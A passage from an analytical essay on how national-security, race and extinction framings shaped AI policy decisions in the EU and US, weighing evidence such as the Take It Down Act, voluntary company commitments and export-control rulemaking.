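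The amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties cover uses such as hiring and credit, where discrimination is a leading concern. The EU therefore strengthened protection against one present harm while delaying it for others. Supporters of the delay cited simpler rules, unfinished technical standards, and Europe's competitiveness.

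The United States had acted on a similar harm earlier, in May 2025, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The House had passed it 409 to 2. Congress legislated on a present harm despite two years of warnings about extinction and China, which counts against the distraction hypothesis. But it might have passed other bills if it had heard fewer such warnings.

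### Reading cause from these decisions

Coxon's resignation cannot have given Anthropic the idea of a coordinated pause, because the company had already raised it in June. The resignation may, however, have affected when Amodei published his essay and how many people read it. Biden and Trump described AI very differently, but both obtained voluntary promises from leading companies, which weakens the case that framing explains those promises. The likelier cause is that Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so neither president could require companies to make these commitments.

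Existing law also affects which framing appears to win. Officials who invoked national security could use the Defense Production Act, procurement rules and export controls, all of which predate ChatGPT. No comparable law lets officials act on the grounds that AI threatens humanity. They may therefore describe a danger as a national security matter because doing so gives them legal authority, even if they fear something else. Biden's reporting rule is a likely example.

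The choice of law then affects whose objections the government must consider. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and defend the final rule in court if someone sues. Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements, and an interim final rule like the one on remote access can take effect before officials have considered any comments. This is one of the firmest links between the national-security frame and a narrower debate, because it follows from the statute, regardless of anyone's motives or the rule's merits.

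Histories like these are much weaker evidence about how much a frame mattered. Nobody can know whether Trump would have accepted a slowdown in September 2026 without the race argument, but his dislike of regulation and worry about the economy suggest he would not have. The best-known decisions are also a biased sample. If a senator's staff dropped a bill because a colleague said it would help China, there would be no vote or press release to record it, even though this is the kind of narrowing critics describe.

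Internal documents could settle some of this. Earlier drafts of the September commitments would show whether anyone proposed a limit on pace and, if so, who removed it and what reason they gave. Records of the June suspension would show whether officials had evidence that the safeguards on Anthropic's models could fail, and whether they applied the same test to other companies' models.
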